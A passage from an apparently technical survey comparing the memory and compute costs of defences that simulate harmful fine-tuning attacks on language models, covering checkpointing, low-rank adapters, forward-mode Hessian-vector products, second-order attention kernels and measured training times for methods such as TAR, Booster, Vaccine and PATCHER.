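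The table compares these options for a 64-step attack on the 8-billion-weight model. Every row except the first-order method's assumes that the defender recomputes the inner gradients. The memory column covers only stored weights in 16-bit form.

| Method | Stored copies | Memory for copies | Units per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order outer gradient | 1 | 16 GB | 65 |
| Truncation to the last two steps | 3 | 48 GB | 71 |
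| Repeated halving | 7 | 112 GB | up to 449 |
| Checkpoint at every eighth step | 15 | 240 GB | 313 |
| Every state stored | 64 | 1,024 GB | 257 |

Low-rank adapters reduce the memory each inner state takes. A rank-16 change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 128 times fewer numbers than the matrix. If that ratio held for the whole model, each inner state would take 0.125 GB and all 64 would take 8 GB. Adapters save much less computation, because every inner step still runs the whole model. They also limit the simulation to attacks that use adapters.

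### Exact gradients with smaller activations

Checkpointing and adapters reduce the memory used by stored weights, but activations can also use a lot of memory. Kemaev and colleagues reduce activation memory by changing how the software calculates each Hessian-vector product.

Automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute gradients, has two modes. Reverse mode runs the calculation forwards, stores the intermediate results and then works backwards through them. Training uses this mode because it gives the slope of one output with respect to every input. Forward mode calculates how the output changes when the inputs move in one chosen direction. It runs alongside the original calculation, so it doesn't have to store the intermediate results.

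Standard programs use reverse mode twice, first to compute the inner gradient and then to differentiate it. The second use must also store the intermediate results of the first backward pass. Kemaev and colleagues instead differentiate the inner gradient with forward mode. This works because the Hessian is symmetric, so the vector-Hessian product that the backward calculation needs has the same entries as the Hessian-vector product, which forward mode computes efficiently. The gradient is still exact, and the change takes only a few lines of code.

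In what its developers call a representative setting, MixFlow-MG reduced active memory by up to 95% and running time by 25%. They also demonstrated it on a much simpler model, with a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix and two inner steps. The savings in memory and time grew to as much as 85% as they lengthened the calculation within each step. They turned off some compiler optimisations for this demonstration, so it may exaggerate the gain over ordinary software.

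The method doesn't shrink the stored weights, so a long attack on a large model would still need checkpointing. Kemaev and colleagues also consider it an open question whether truncated unrolling works when the outer step adjusts billions of parameters. Defending a current language model against harmful fine-tuning involves an outer step of that size, since it adjusts all the model's weights.

### Attention without second derivatives

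The software that makes attention fast is another obstacle. For a text of $N$ tokens, an attention layer computes a table of $N^2$ scores, one for each pair of tokens. FlashAttention, a widely used program for this calculation, avoids storing the whole table by processing it in small tiles that fit in the GPU's fastest memory. It keeps a few totals for each row and recomputes the tiles during the backward pass.

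Programmers wrote both passes by hand. Automatic differentiation can't derive a second backward pass from such code, so someone has to write that too. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Some of the results are sums over the table's rows and others over its columns, so a single sweep through the tiles can't conveniently produce both. The second derivative also needs two new totals for every row, one of which depends on the other. A direct approach would sweep through the tiles four times.

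A defender can avoid the problem by using ordinary attention, which automatic differentiation can handle, but long texts then need too much memory. For a batch of four texts of 8,192 tokens each, one set of attention scores for a layer with 12 heads takes 6.4 GB in 16-bit form, and the calculation needs several such sets. In tests by Givans and colleagues, this single layer used all 80 GB of a GPU's memory.

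The program FlashBoB needs only two sweeps. The later formulas use the new row totals only in simple multiplications and subtractions, so the program can add up everything else first and correct the sums at the end of each row. On the same kind of layer, it handled 262,144 tokens. Across ten complete models, it was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the best exact alternative that fitted in memory, and it allowed texts 2 to 8 times as long.

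Givans and colleagues also trained a model on a billion tokens with Sophia-H, an optimiser that uses Hessian-vector products. FlashBoB reduced time and peak memory by a factor of 2.2. In a comparison that isolated the new attention code, the factor was between 1.22 and 1.70.

For defences against harmful fine-tuning, the benefit of a program like FlashBoB depends on the length of the examples. At 512 tokens, the score tables are 256 times smaller than at 8,192, so the set that took 6.4 GB would take only 25 MB. A defender who trains on short requests and answers could use ordinary attention without reaching this memory limit. Such a program would be much more useful for long documents or many-turn conversations. First-order methods and finite differences avoid the problem because they use only ordinary gradients.

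### Measured hours and gigabytes

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports measured times and memory for PATCHER and four other methods, presumably on the 1.5-billion-weight model from its main experiments. The last column shows the training time per outer update.

| Method | Outer updates | Hours | Memory | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
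| Plain fine-tuning | 15,000 | 1.00 | 35.03 GB | 0.24 |
| Vaccine | 15,000 | 1.33 | 35.50 GB | 0.32 |
| Booster | 15,000 | 3.32 | 54.25 GB | 0.80 |
| TAR | 250 | 2.50 | 70.57 GB | 36 |
| PATCHER | 15,000 | 2.25 | 44.05 GB | 0.54 |

Booster simulates one attack step and TAR simulates 64, yet Booster took longer to train because it made 60 times as many updates. The PATCHER paper limited TAR to 250 updates to keep its training budget similar to those of the other methods. Each TAR update took about 45 times as long as a Booster update. At that rate, TAR would need 150 hours to make the 15,000 updates that Booster made. Comparing methods by total training time therefore requires knowing how many updates each one made.

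Counting gradients predicts some of these times well. Booster calculates three gradients per update and took 3.32 times as long as plain fine-tuning. PATCHER calculates two per update, one at the released weights and one at the attacked weights. Its 300 attack steps are spread over 1,000 updates, which adds 0.3 gradients per update. The total of 2.3 is close to the measured ratio of 2.25.

The count overestimates Vaccine's training time. Its two passes should take two units, or about 1.7 if the first pass skips the gradients for the weights, but training took only a third longer than plain fine-tuning. Such differences can depend on the software and on how fully each method uses the GPU, so the count is better for comparing long attacks with short ones than for predicting exact training times.

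Memory use depends partly on where the perturbation acts. Vaccine perturbs activations and needed only 0.5 GB more than plain fine-tuning. PATCHER stores a displacement for every weight and needed 9 GB more. Booster needed 19 GB more, enough for about three extra lists of 1.5 billion 32-bit numbers. These lists could hold the separate gradients that Booster combines.

TAR used twice as much memory as plain fine-tuning even though it doesn't differentiate through the attack. On a model of this size, storing all 64 inner states in 16-bit form to compute an exact gradient would take another 192 GB.

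The parallel version of PATCHER took 1.55 hours and 90.97 GB. It runs the attack and the defence on separate GPUs, so the load on each is only slightly higher than for the ordinary version. If it used two GPUs throughout, it took 3.1 GPU-hours, compared with 2.25 for the ordinary version on one. It also simulated 500 attack steps at a time instead of 300. Extra GPUs can't easily shorten a single attack, because each step starts from the result of the one before, but they let the defender keep training while the next attack runs.
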